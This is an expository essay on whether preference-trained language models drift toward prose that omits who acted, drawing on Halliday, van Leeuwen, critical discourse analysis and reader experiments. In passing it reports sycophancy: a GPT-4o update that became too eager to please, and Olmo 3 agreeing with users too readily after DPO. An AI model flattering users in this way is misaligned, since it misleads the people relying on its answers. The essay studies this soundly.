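# Do preference-trained language models drift toward agentless institutional prose?

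## The question and the training it concerns

Preference training is a stage in making AI assistants. Developers collect judgments about which of two answers is better and use them to adjust a language model to produce more answers like the better ones. Some critics hold that this also pushes the model toward institutional prose, which uses many abstract nouns and often leaves out who did what.

An edit by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini illustrates the charge. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which commercial models revised essays that students wrote in 2021. In one essay, gpt-5-mini changed "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber" to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". The revision leaves out the people involved. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental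 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation, Uber was testing a self-driving car on a public road, the operator in the driver's seat was looking down toward her phone, and the car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the street. The Board faulted the operator, Uber's oversight of its operators, the Arizona transport department's oversight of such tests, and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired.

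The student's wording doesn't name a responsible person either; it describes a car as having hands. The Board's title is in much the same style as the model's edit, and people presumably wrote it. gpt-5-mini's edits can also add a person. Another student wrote "There may be opposition to self-driving cars", and one of the model's versions opens the passage with "I understand, however". Pairs like these illustrate the charge, but testing it requires counts over many texts.

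Critics usually state the complaint more loosely. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports the view of Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, that chasing "ChatGPT level polish" dulls authentic voices and leads to a "LinkedIn average" of bland corporate speech. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, says he thinks the chatty style of current assistants comes almost entirely from the work developers do after the base model is finished. He thinks that averaging many people's preferences suppresses quirks, and that training for neutrality removes the opinions good writing needs. Neither complaint is specifically about sentences that leave out who acts. A research version appears in *The Deontic Gap* (2026), which examines how models express obligation and describes their habit as "register fixation", meaning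 that they have learned from formal text and keep to its style. The paper suggests several causes together, including exposure to formal writing and a preference for measured advice that comes from a different stage of training, instruction tuning.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large base model from Meta prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida, and some lines later was writing about plant breeders' rights. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

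Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers gather prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they did this for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe later assistants built on, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Lambert says this stage teaches format and the basics of following instructions.

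Preference training starts from comparisons instead of examples. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by giving each answer a numerical score. The assistant then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert describes preference training as "largely about *style* of language", which is why it is the first stage to suspect of affecting prose.

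Verifiable-reward training is also reinforcement learning, but a program sets the reward by checking the answer, such as whether a number is right or code passes its tests. The quality of the prose does not affect the reward. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) propose in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that this kind of training, together with limits on the length of text a model can handle, pushes models to compress their writing in ways that make it harder to understand. If they are right, some of the faults that critics blame on people's preferences may come mostly from other causes.

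The order of the stages varies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One variant, RL-Zero, skips the first two stages. Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through a round of reinforcement learning before DPO, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). The developers of Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 have published checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the end of each stage, so outsiders can give every copy the same prompts and see at which stage a writing habit appears.

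The stages overlap more than their names suggest, and Olmo 3 is a good example because its developers documented everything. Its base model was trained on some instruction data and worked-out reasoning late in its first phase of training, so it did not learn from web text alone. In the supervised stage of the Instruct version, the developers replaced older example answers with new ones by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI assistant that had itself been post-trained. By imitating these answers, Olmo 3 could pick up any style GPT-4.1 had acquired in post-training, before Olmo 3 had any preference training. The last stage covers general chat as well as mathematics and code, so not all of it relies on answers that a program can check.

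### Who supplies the judgments

"People's preferences" is a loose description of what goes into preference training. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. Contractors' working conditions may matter too. Interconnects points out that companies often pay such workers per item, which gives the workers a reason to pass over an answer that takes longer to appreciate.

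Users are another source. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an update to the GPT-4o model in April 2025 added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, because the model had become too eager to please. The company thought the signal had probably contributed, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Other signals rewarded correctness, safety and agreement with OpenAI's written rules for its models.

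Increasingly, another model does the judging. For much of Olmo 3's preference data, the developers had a large model, Qwen3 32B, write the preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, write the rejected one. They assumed the large model's answer would be better, so neither a person nor a model compared the two. For the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models. Both methods favored long answers, so Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat data to keep the paired answers within 100 tokens (word pieces) of each other. They made no similar correction for grammar. People did some of the judging at the end, when the developers chose between finished versions partly by what they call a "vibe test", trying the model and seeing how it felt.

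In the Qwen pairs, training strengthens whatever the large model does more often than the small one. If the large model more often leaves out who did something, Olmo 3 will learn to do the same, even though nobody said they preferred it.

### Register, and two kinds of agent

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as news reports or casual talk. The institutional register is the impersonal, noun-heavy prose typical of administrations, companies and official reports. In some fields, people write little else. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) examined published research on generative AI in higher education. Simple search rules found 800 passive constructions, and 780 of them named no doer, though by the paper's own account these counts are not a precise measure of grammar. One of its examples is "Governance is needed", which doesn't specify who convenes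 the meetings, pays or enforces the rules. A model that wrote about universities this way would be writing as researchers in the field already do.

Any comparison between models and people therefore has to hold the register fixed, which is hard for a chat assistant. Clark and colleagues compared chat with film and television subtitles, coding sessions with posts from the question site StackExchange, and model essays with student essays on the same assignments. The essays are a close match, but subtitles are mostly scripted talk between characters, and few people talk to an assistant that way.

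The agent of an event is the person or body that does it. (The word has a different sense in "AI agent", a program that carries out tasks on its own.) The agent need not be the grammatical subject. The council is the agent in both "The council cut the benefits" and "The benefits were cut by the council". "The benefits were cut" leaves the agent out, and several other English constructions do the same. The reader loses nothing if the previous sentence has just named the council, so an omission matters only when the reader cannot tell from the surrounding text who acted.

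A text can also leave out its writer, which is separate from leaving out the agent. "I regret that mistakes were made" shows its writer but doesn't say who made the mistakes, while "The council cut the benefits in March" says who acted but doesn't show its writer. Sometimes one edit removes both. In one of the essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used, a student wrote that "we are always looking for the 'next thing'", and Google's gemini-2.5-flash changed this to "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement drives innovation across industries". The student's "we" had included the writer among the people doing the looking. But complaints about lost voice and forced neutrality are mainly about the writer, and a drop in a text's use of "I" is weak evidence about whether it names the people who did things.

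### Five claims

The charge against preference training combines five claims:

1. Tuned models omit agents more often than people do in the same kind of text.
2. Tuned models omit agents more often than their own base models do.
3. The change arises in preference training.
4. Raters or reward models favor answers that omit agents.
5. The omission changes what readers understand.

Each of these claims can be false while others are true. If tuned models omit more agents than people do, they might have inherited the habit from base models, which learn from a great deal of formal text. Alternatively, a base model might omit fewer agents than people do, and tuning could bring it up to the human level. Claim 2 would then be true and claim 1 false. Abdulhai and colleagues compared tuned models with students, not with base models, which leaves claim 2 open.

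Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, made these comparisons separately for words that models overuse, such as "delve". They took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, cut each in half, and had a base version and a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 write the second half. This let them compare the tuned model's text with both the base model's text and the scientists' original halves. In a separate experiment, they asked 400 people to choose between abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the suspect words and one with few. They recruited the participants in the Global South because AI companies often find their raters there. The same design would allow separate tests of claims 1, 2 and 4 for missing agents.

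Comparing the base and tuned Llama models would not settle claim 3 because, as Juzek and Ward acknowledge, they differ in more than preference training. Meta also trained the tuned model to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that this other training makes a model overuse words, but it might still affect grammar. Finding the responsible stage requires checkpoints from throughout training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used such checkpoints to trace how often Olmo 3 agreed too readily with the user. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high through verifiable-reward training. A similar jump in missing agents at the DPO stage would support claim 3, while a jump during supervised fine-tuning would count against it.

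Even a jump in agentless prose at the preference stage would not show that raters prefer it. They might want answers that sound balanced or thorough, and such answers might happen to name fewer people. Abdulhai and colleagues similarly speculate that training for approval from people in general yields text that most of them find convincing. The omission would then be a by-product, and claim 4 would need evidence from pairs of answers that differ only in whether they name the agent. Raters could also favor omission so slightly that training on their choices has no detectable effect.

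Claim 5 is about readers, so counting constructions cannot test it. Readers may fill in the missing agent from what they already know, and then even a large rise in omission would do them little harm. But if they do not realize that anyone was responsible, the omission matters even where a model leaves out no more agents than a human official would.

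## How English clauses leave out the doer

Constructions that leave out the agent differ in what else they omit and in how easily a reader can work out who acted. Critics of institutional prose took much of their grammar from the linguist Michael Halliday, whose account of the clause separates what happened from what caused it.

In school grammar, a transitive verb is one that takes an object. Halliday (1967), in *Notes on transitivity and theme in English*, uses "transitivity" more broadly, for the choices English speakers make when they represent processes and relations, and the people and objects that take part in them. A clause has a process, usually a verb, and one or more participants, usually nouns. It may also have circumstances, such as a time or a place. In "The council cut Maria's benefits in May", the process is "cut", the participants are the council and the benefits, and "in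 May" is a circumstance.

Halliday and Matthiessen, in *Halliday's Introduction to Functional Grammar*, sort processes into kinds, including doing and happening, sensing, and being and having. Writers can leave out the person who thinks something as well as the person who does something, as in "The claim was thought to be false."

Halliday also analyzed clauses by causation, in what is called the ergative view. The blog post *The Ergative Pattern* (2018) reproduces a passage in which Halliday and his co-author Christian Matthiessen compare "the lion chased the tourist" with "the tourist ran". The tourist runs in both, but the lion causes the running in the first and the tourist starts it in the second. Another passage, in *Transitive Variants Viewed Ergatively* (2018), calls the participant involved in the process the Medium and the participant that brings it about the Agent. When a sergeant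 marches prisoners, the prisoners are the Medium and the sergeant is the Agent. Likewise, when the council cuts Maria's benefits, the benefits are the Medium and the council is the Agent. Halliday's Agent can be a lion, but the charge against language models concerns agents that are people and institutions.

A clause can be complete with a Medium and no Agent. *Construing experience in Spanish* illustrates this with "He broke the window" and "The window broke". Both can describe the same event, but the grammar of the second sentence gives no sign that a person has been left out.

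### One event in seven forms

The table rewrites the sentence about Maria with seven constructions. An agent is recoverable if the reader can identify it from the surrounding text.

| Construction | Example | What goes missing | Is the agent recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless passive | Maria's benefits were cut in May. | The council | Only if the text names the council elsewhere |
| Nominalization | The cut in Maria's benefits left her short of rent. | The council, the date and the verb's tense | Only if the text names the council elsewhere |
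| Intransitive verb | Maria's benefits fell in May. | The council, and any sign that somebody acted | Only if the text also connects the council with the fall |
| Inanimate subject | A review cut Maria's benefits in May. | The council, with the review in its place | Only if the text shows whose review it was |
| "It is necessary to" | It was necessary to cut Maria's benefits in May. | The council, and whoever judged the cut necessary | Only if the text names them elsewhere |
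| Existential "there was" | There was a cut in Maria's benefits in May. | The council | Only if the text names the council elsewhere |
| Participial clause | Having cut Maria's benefits in May, the council reviewed her case. | Nothing | Yes, from the main clause |

An agentless passive is a passive clause with no "by" phrase. "Maria's benefits were cut" leaves out the council but still implies that somebody cut them. Adding a purpose shows this. "Maria's benefits were cut to save money" makes sense, and the reader assumes that whoever cut them wanted to save the money. "Maria's benefits fell to save money" is odd because it doesn't imply anyone who could have had that aim. A reader of the passive can at least ask who cut the benefits, while a reader of "fell" may suppose that Maria started earning more or that a temporary payment ran out.

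In *The representation of social actors*, the linguist Theo van Leeuwen discusses a similar doubt about the sentence "The door of the playhouse opened and the teacher looked in". The teacher probably opened the door, but it could have been the wind. "Open", "close", "end" and "change" all work with or without an Agent. "Cut" doesn't work this way when it means reducing a payment, so a writer who wants an intransitive verb has to use another, such as "fell".

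An inanimate subject is a thing or idea in the place where the verb would normally have a living doer. "A review cut Maria's benefits" looks complete because it has a subject and an object, but it leaves out the people who carried out the review and whoever acted on the result. In other cases, there is no particular doer the writer should have named. "Inflation cut the value of Maria's benefits" describes the effect of many people's decisions about prices.

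"It was necessary to cut Maria's benefits" leaves out who had to make the cut and who thought it necessary. Adding "for the council" after "necessary" identifies only who had to make the cut. The sentence also doesn't establish that the cut happened, since a writer could continue, "but the council found the money elsewhere", without contradiction.

A participial clause is built on a form such as "having cut" or "citing", and its agent is usually the subject of the main clause. In "Citing a shortfall, the council cut Maria's benefits", the council cited the shortfall. In "Having cut Maria's benefits in May, the savings went on road repairs", the subject is "the savings", which can't have cut the benefits, so the agent is missing. With a past participle such as "cut", the subject of the main clause is the thing acted on. In "Cut in May, Maria's benefits no longer covered her rent", that subject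 is the benefits, and the council isn't mentioned.

A clause can have a human subject and still not identify the agent. People say "They've cut Maria's benefits" without having anyone specific in mind. *Construing experience in Spanish* lists a similar use of the third person plural as one way Spanish speakers avoid naming a participant directly. This is ordinary talk rather than institutional prose, and a search for passives and abstract nouns would miss it.

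### What a verb loses when it becomes a noun

A nominalization is a noun made from a verb or adjective, such as "reduction" from "reduce". Halliday explains it through grammatical metaphor, a term he introduced in 1985, according to *Grammatical Metaphor in Scientific Discourse* (Sušinskienė, 2004). A grammatical metaphor expresses a meaning in a grammatical form other than its usual one. *Language change in scientific discourse* (Randaccio, 2004) lists the usual forms: verbs for processes, nouns for participants, adverbs and prepositional phrases for circumstances, and conjunctions for the logical links between events. Halliday called wording that uses these forms "congruent".

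The blog post *The Reification Of Experience In Scientific Models* (2022) reproduces an example from Halliday and Matthiessen in which the everyday wording "A attracts B, so B moves" becomes the scientific wording "attraction causes movement". Both verbs become nouns, the conjunction "so" becomes the verb "causes", and A and B are left out. The same changes turn "The council cut Maria's benefits, so she fell behind with the rent" into "The reduction in benefits caused rent arrears", which mentions neither the council nor Maria.

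To see each loss separately, suppose a writer replaces "The council may have cut Maria's benefits in May" with "the cut".

The noun "cut" has no tense, so "the cut" could be past, present or planned, whereas "may have cut" places the possible event in the past. Halliday and Matthiessen write that processes "lose their location in time" when people recast them as things. A writer can restore the time with a phrase such as "last May's cut", but English grammar doesn't require it.

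Turning a verb into a noun can also remove modality, the part of a clause that shows how likely, necessary or desirable the writer takes something to be. English often expresses modality with verbs such as "may" and "should". A noun cannot combine with these verbs, so the doubt in "may have cut" disappears unless the writer adds an adjective such as "possible" or "alleged".

When a verb is turned into a noun, naming the participants becomes optional. In an active statement, the verb "cut", in the sense of "reduce", needs both a subject and an object, so "The council cut in May" is incomplete. "The cut came in May" is a complete sentence, though it mentions neither the council nor what it cut. The writer can still include both, as in "the council's cut to Maria's benefits", which identifies the agent as clearly as "The council cut Maria's benefits" does.

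Using a noun for the event also makes the event harder to deny. If someone says that the council cut Maria's benefits, a listener can answer, "No, it didn't." The same answer to "The cut in Maria's benefits caused her arrears" denies only that the cut caused the arrears. Halliday and his co-author James Martin wrote that "you can argue with a clause but you can't argue with a nominal group", meaning a noun and the words attached to it. They overstate the point a little, since a listener can always ask, "What cut?", but the listener has to interrupt the argument to do so. The existential form, "There was a cut in Maria's benefits", avoids this difficulty because it asserts that the cut happened, so "No, there wasn't" denies exactly that. The agent is still missing, but that is because of the noun "cut", and "there was" leaves out nothing more.

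In *The Language of Critical Discourse Analysis*, Michael Billig quotes the linguist Roger Fowler, who said that a nominal form deletes the participants, the time and the modality. Fowler compared "allegations" with a full clause that identifies who alleged that somebody did something. Billig also cites another linguist, Ronald Langacker, who observed that the change is easy in only one direction. Anyone who knows English can turn "Police attack protestors" into "An attack on protestors occurred", but they can't recover the first sentence from the second alone, because the second leaves out the police.

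These losses occur only when the noun still refers to an event, and many nouns with a nominalizing ending don't. "Pollution" comes from "pollute" and counts as a nominalization by its form, but in "Pollution in the river is worse in summer" it refers to substances in the water. Their source may be a factory that the sentence leaves out, or runoff from thousands of gardens. In "the pollution of the river by the mill", the word refers to an event, and "by the mill" names the agent. "Government" also comes from a verb, but a government can itself be the agent of a sentence.

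*Technical Terms vs Grammatical Metaphors* (2022) quotes Halliday and Matthiessen as saying that almost all technical terms begin as grammatical metaphors and then become impossible to unpack. If "engine failure" became a technical term, it would name a thing in its own right and no longer stand for "an engine fails". On this account, turning every such noun back into a verb would sometimes change the meaning.

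Billig points out that "nominalization" can refer to several things. It can mean the rules by which speakers make nouns from verbs, or the history by which a noun such as "reference" entered the language. It can mean a supposed mental step, in which a writer first thinks of a clause and then turns it into a noun. Finding "reduction" in a text is no evidence that its writer took this step. The word can also describe a change between two texts, for which the evidence is much better because both wordings are available. For example, gemini-2.5-flash changed the student's "we are always looking for" to "the relentless pursuit".

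### Suppression, backgrounding and impersonalization

Van Leeuwen works in critical discourse analysis, the study of how language choices carry and hide power. He starts from the people involved in an event, whom he calls social actors, and asks how a text represents them. He doesn't start from grammar because a search for subjects and "by" phrases would miss some expressions of agency, such as the possessive in "our intake of migrants" or the adjective in "public support". The grammatical subject may also be the person acted on. In "Maria received a cut in her benefits", Maria is the subject of an active verb, but somebody else cut her benefits.

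Van Leeuwen uses the term "suppression" for cases where a text mentions an action but never mentions the person or body responsible. His main example is "Our Race Odyssey", a 1990 *Sydney Morning Herald* article about immigration. The article cites public opinion surveys without identifying who conducted them. He observes that this removes one way to challenge their results.

Backgrounding is milder: the writer leaves the actor out next to a particular action but mentions them elsewhere, and the reader can infer the connection "with reasonable (though never total) certainty". The participial clause about Maria is an example, because the main clause names the council. Many infinitives also background the actor. In "The council decided to cut Maria's benefits", the council is the understood subject of "to cut".

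Most of the other constructions in the table could be either suppression or backgrounding, depending on the surrounding text. "Maria's benefits were cut in May" is suppression in a letter that never mentions the council, and backgrounding in a letter that opens, "The council has finished its review of your claim." A tagger like the one in *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) can quickly detect passives in millions of texts, but detecting a passive doesn't show whether the reader knows who acted.

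Impersonalization is van Leeuwen's term for representing people by something that isn't human. Inanimate subjects often do this. In "Australia was bringing in about 70,000 migrants a year", a place stands for the people who ran the policy. In "the report noted", a document stands for its writers. In the sentence about a mortar shell that "slammed into Sarajevo's marketplace", a weapon stands for whoever fired it. "A review cut Maria's benefits" resembles the report example if the review is a document, and "A computer system cut Maria's benefits" resembles the shell example. A quality can also stand for people, as in the immigration article's phrase "unwanted problems" for some migrants.

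Halliday and van Leeuwen disagree about some of these. By van Leeuwen's account, Halliday would not call "the report confirms" a metaphor, because English grammar doesn't require a human subject for verbs of saying. Van Leeuwen objects more generally to the idea of congruent wording. He sees "the report confirms" as one of several ways to refer to the people who wrote the report, and he does not want to treat any of these wordings as the literal one. "The report confirms" suits settings where a statement gets its authority from an office or an official kind of document. In literature, where authority comes from the author, he would expect "Shakespeare says" instead of "the play says".

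The objection is partly valid for a comparison between models and people. "The council cut Maria's benefits" helps show what the other forms leave out, but that doesn't mean every writer had that sentence available and chose to avoid it. Van Leeuwen himself still needs fixed labels for the people in a text to compare how the text treats them. He calls the labels a kind of calibration and says they are no more transparent than other wording.

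He also allows that some exclusions are innocent, because writers leave out what they think readers already know or what they think doesn't matter to them. It is often hard to tell which omissions these are. The immigration article mentions "stopping immigration" without naming who would do it, and the text alone doesn't show why. Van Leeuwen suggests that the writer may have assumed that readers knew, or that a more detailed account might have made them feel sorry for the people stopped.

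Patterns across a text provide a little more evidence. The writer backgrounded migrants in 17 percent of cases in the part of the article about racism in other countries, and in 36 percent in the part about Australian policy. Van Leeuwen doesn't claim much for such counts, and this is only one article, but the difference shows that a single average for a text can hide a lot of variation.

An omission is hardest to find when the writer leaves out the action as well as the actor. If a summary of Maria's case says only that she is behind with her rent, it contains no passive or abstract noun to show that the council has been left out. Van Leeuwen calls this radical exclusion and says that an analyst can find it only by comparing accounts of the same events.

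### Why science and administration use these forms

Halliday thought that scientific writers needed nominalization for their arguments. Randaccio summarizes his view that it evolved to present the world as logical relations among abstract entities. Nouns also pack information tightly. Casteling (2013), in *The Logic of Nominal Groups*, cites Halliday's example "glass crack growth rate", which uses four words where "how quickly cracks in glass grow" uses six. The longer version is easier for most readers, but the shorter one fits more easily inside another sentence, such as "Glass crack growth rate increases with humidity". Neither version leaves out a doer, because cracks can grow without anyone's help.

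Nouns also let a writer refer back to a result and build on it. Halliday called the opening part of a clause, which establishes what the clause is about, its Theme. In scientific argument, each sentence builds on the one before, and a noun can condense a whole clause from the first sentence into the Theme of the second. The same thing happens in "The council cut Maria's benefits in May. The cut left her unable to pay the rent." The noun "cut" leaves out the agent, but the reader already knows from the first sentence that it was the council. Billig describes this as nominalization within a text and notes that Halliday and Martin found it common in scientific writing.

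The agentless passive can also leave out the doer. In "Maria depends on her housing benefit. It was cut in May", the passive keeps the benefit as the topic, whereas "The council cut it in May" would make the council the topic. But readers of the passive version don't learn who cut the benefit unless the writer names the council elsewhere.

These examples come mostly from science, but administrators have the same needs and must also write rules for events that haven't happened yet. "Claimants may appeal against any reduction within one month" covers every reduction, whichever official makes it and for whatever reason. Naming a particular official would make the rule wrong. A noun also lets an office count events of the same kind, as in "Reductions rose by a tenth last year", which would be awkward to say with a separate clause for each claimant.

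However, the need for a noun does not explain every missing agent. "Notice of any reduction is required" is a poor rule because readers can't tell who must give the notice. "The council must give notice of any reduction" is two words longer, but it keeps the noun and names the responsible body. "The council's cut" is only slightly longer than "the cut" and works just as well at the start of a sentence. Halliday's reasons explain why these registers contain so many nominalizations, but they explain a missing agent only where there was no agent, where the reader already knows who it was, or where the statement is meant to hold whoever it is.

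## What critical linguists say this prose hides, and whether readers are misled

Linguists accused newspapers and officials of using grammar to hide responsibility long before anyone accused language models of it. Roger Fowler, Bob Hodge, Gunther Kress and Tony Trew made this case in *Language and Control* (1979), drawing on Halliday's grammar to ask whose interests a choice of construction serves. Their approach became known as critical linguistics, and critical discourse analysis grew out of it.

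Critical linguists begin by arguing that passives and nominalizations let a writer omit the agent. Billig quotes their example of a university's application regulations, where a passive allowed "a discreet silence" about who might refuse to admit an applicant, which a rejected applicant would need to know in order to complain.

They also objected to turning verbs into nouns. In *Language in the News* (1991), Fowler wrote that this makes processes "assume the status of things" that people can count and accumulate like capital. A company that announces "a restructuring" can discuss its size, cost and timing without describing it as something managers are doing to their staff. On this account, official writers use such nouns to make existing arrangements look like objective facts that nobody could change. The noun can then become the subject of a verb, which leaves a reader who dislikes the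 outcome with nobody to object to. Economists and journalists, for example, write that "market forces dictate" something when in fact many people bought and sold at various prices.

Fowler recalled that the group had called nominalization "inherently potentially mystificatory", meaning that it always gives writers a way to hide something, whether or not they use it. To show that a particular writer has hidden something this way, an analyst needs another wording to compare. Kress and Trew (1978), in *Ideological transformation of discourse*, made their own by rewriting a *Sunday Times* text according to "clarity rules". Such a rewrite shows that another wording was possible, but not why the journalist didn't use it.

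### The Salisbury shootings

Trew's chapter of *Language and Control* has a better comparison, because two newspapers reported the same event. On June 1, 1975, police in Salisbury, the capital of white-ruled Rhodesia (now Harare, Zimbabwe), shot and killed Africans in the township of Highfield. The next day, the headline in *The Guardian* began "Police shoot 11 dead", while the one in *The Times* began "Rioting blacks shot dead by police".

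Both headlines identify the police as the agent. *The Guardian* used an active verb with the police as its subject, while *The Times* used a passive and put the police in a "by" phrase after the people they killed. The *Times* report then opened with an agentless passive, "Eleven Africans were shot dead", but added in the same sentence that the police had opened fire. In van Leeuwen's terms this is backgrounding, since a reader can easily work out who did the shooting.

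Trew then followed the story into the next day's paper, where the police were less prominent. *The Times* now wrote of riots "in which 13 Africans were killed", and its editorial spoke of "the rioting and sad loss of life". Someone who read only the editorial would learn that there had been a riot and that people had died, and might reasonably suppose that the rioters had killed them. This could happen without any sentence being false, because each writer shortened what the paper had already reported and left out the agent, among other details.

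The comparison is persuasive about how wording can shift, but it is weaker evidence about grammar alone. *The Times* called the dead "rioting blacks" and *The Guardian* called them "African demonstrators", and this difference in vocabulary could affect readers more than the passive does. The comparison also covers only one event. Regular readers of *The Times* had seen the police named the day before, so the later omissions might have misled only people who came to the story late.

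### Bureaucratic and managerial language

Norman Fairclough, a linguist at Lancaster University, extended the argument from newspapers to the language of institutions. In several books, including *Critical Discourse Analysis* (1995), he studied how public language changes along with market economies. He wrote about universities that had begun to describe themselves the way businesses do, and about the British government's language of welfare reform.

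In *New Labour, New Language?* (2000), Fairclough examined a government text about the global economy that described capital as "mobile" and added that technology "can migrate quickly" and that "goods can be made in low cost countries". The adjective, the intransitive verb and the agentless passive all leave out the same agent. Fairclough pointed out that the government could have written that multinational corporations move capital and technology from place to place and make goods where costs are low. A reader of his version can ask whether the corporations should do so and whether a government could stop them. The original presents these things as simply happening, which leaves only the question of how Britain should adapt.

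This kind of prose resembles what critics dislike in language models more than a crime report does, and it is also harder to judge. The government might have had no particular corporation in mind, and "multinational corporations" is vague. But the agents were a recognizable group, and naming them would have taken only two words.

In a later book that Billig quotes, Fairclough draws the general conclusion that nominalization "can obfuscate agency, and therefore responsibility". By writing "therefore", he assumes that readers who aren't told who acted will hold the agent less responsible. An analyst can tell from the text whether it obscures agency, but showing that readers assign less responsibility as a result requires evidence about readers.

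### The dispute over how analysts write

Billig criticized the analysts on different grounds in a 2008 article in *Discourse & Society*. He is sympathetic to their politics and accepts that passives and nominalizations let writers convey less information, but he objects that the analysts use these forms themselves, apparently without noticing. Fairclough had warned that nominalizations and passives "allow the agent of a clause to be deleted", which is a passive that doesn't say who does the deleting. Fowler had written "Deleted in the nominal form are the participants", with the same omission.

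The analysts also make abstract nouns the subjects of verbs and credit them with actions, as they accuse economists of doing with "market forces". Fairclough's sentence "Nominalization turns processes and activities into states and objects", for example, doesn't mention the writers who do this. Billig thinks this matters politically because critics should be trying to change what people do with language, and the analysts' sentences leave those people out. He adds that specialist terms such as "passivization" divide readers into insiders and outsiders, as the East Anglian group (his name for Fowler and his colleagues) had said of other experts' jargon.

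Billig doesn't think any of this refutes the original argument, because people can fail to meet a good standard. He concedes that his own article contains passives. While drafting it, he found that impersonal clauses came to mind easily and that changing them took effort, because he had to supply the missing information.

Three of the people Billig criticized or drew on replied in the same issue. Fairclough opened his reply by thanking Billig for "putting the cat among the pigeons", then asked whether he should be using such metaphors, since people often use metaphors to manipulate others. The joke is also an objection, because hardly any form is safe if misuse by some people makes it suspect. Teun van Dijk, another founder of critical discourse analysis, also attributed the trouble to particular cases of abuse and asked in his title whether nominalization was a problem or a "pseudo-problem".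 In "Incongruent and proud", Halliday's co-author James Martin defended nominalization for its role in building knowledge. Billig answered that the trouble went beyond particular abuses, and the exchange closed with Fairclough's *A brief response to Billig*.

Billig's examples partly support his opponents. When Fairclough writes that a passive allows the agent "to be deleted", every reader knows that writers do the deleting. The sentence applies to any writer, so naming one would add little. If analysts who are alert to the danger can repeatedly omit agents without deceiving anybody, a count of agentless clauses is a poor measure of deception. But Billig is right that the habit had a drawback, because writing of "the conversion" of clauses into nouns let the analysts avoid saying who does the converting, or when.

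Henry Widdowson, a linguist and longtime critic of this kind of analysis, raised a more basic objection in *Discourse analysis: a critical view* (1995) and later in *Text, Context, Pretext* (2004). He distinguished a text, the words on the page, from what people make of it based on what they know and why they are reading. Grammar belongs to the text, so an analyst who says a passive hides responsibility is reporting one reading, by someone with strong political views who was looking for hidden responsibility, and attributing it to everyone else. Widdowson also thought analysts tended to pick features that suited their interpretation. On his view, Trew showed that two newspapers used different words, but not that their readers formed different beliefs.

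Critical linguists may still be right about readers despite this objection, but testing their claim requires giving different wordings to different readers and comparing what they conclude. Several psychologists and economists have since done this.

### Experiments with transitive and intransitive verbs

In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students a story in which a Mrs. Smith accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. About half read a version with transitive verbs: she "ignited the napkin", "toppled the candle" and "overturned the table". The others read that the napkin ignited, the candle toppled and the table overturned. The two versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

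Readers of the transitive version rated Mrs. Smith's blame at an average of 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 for readers of the intransitive version. They also said she should pay more of the $1,500 damage, an average of $935 compared with $689.

In a second experiment, 179 students read one of the same two stories and also learned how much an independent panel had blamed her. Readers of the transitive version still wanted her to pay more ($731) than readers of the intransitive version did ($578). The panel's verdict had a larger effect. The average payment was $426 when the panel assigned little blame and $974 when it assigned a lot.

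For their third experiment, Fausey and Boroditsky recruited 589 people online and used a real event that nearly all of them had heard of. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume on live television and exposed her breast. Participants who read that Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" gave him 39 percent of the blame on average. Those who read that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore" gave him 30 percent and blamed chance more. The wording had a similar effect on people who also watched a video of the incident before or after reading.

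Fausey and Boroditsky point out that none of this concerns passives. They also kept the agent, Mrs. Smith, in both versions of the story. The intransitive version includes the sentence "As she jumped back, the table overturned". Readers had no trouble identifying who was involved, but the intransitive verbs left open whether she knocked the table over or it fell for some other reason.

That makes it difficult to call the readers misled. Fausey and Boroditsky cite work by the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, who argue that two framings of the same event often convey different information, because people take a speaker's choice of words as a clue. Someone who reads "the candle toppled" may reasonably infer that the writer saw the fall as an accident, and so blame Mrs. Smith less. Mrs. Smith is fictional, so neither group of readers got the facts wrong.

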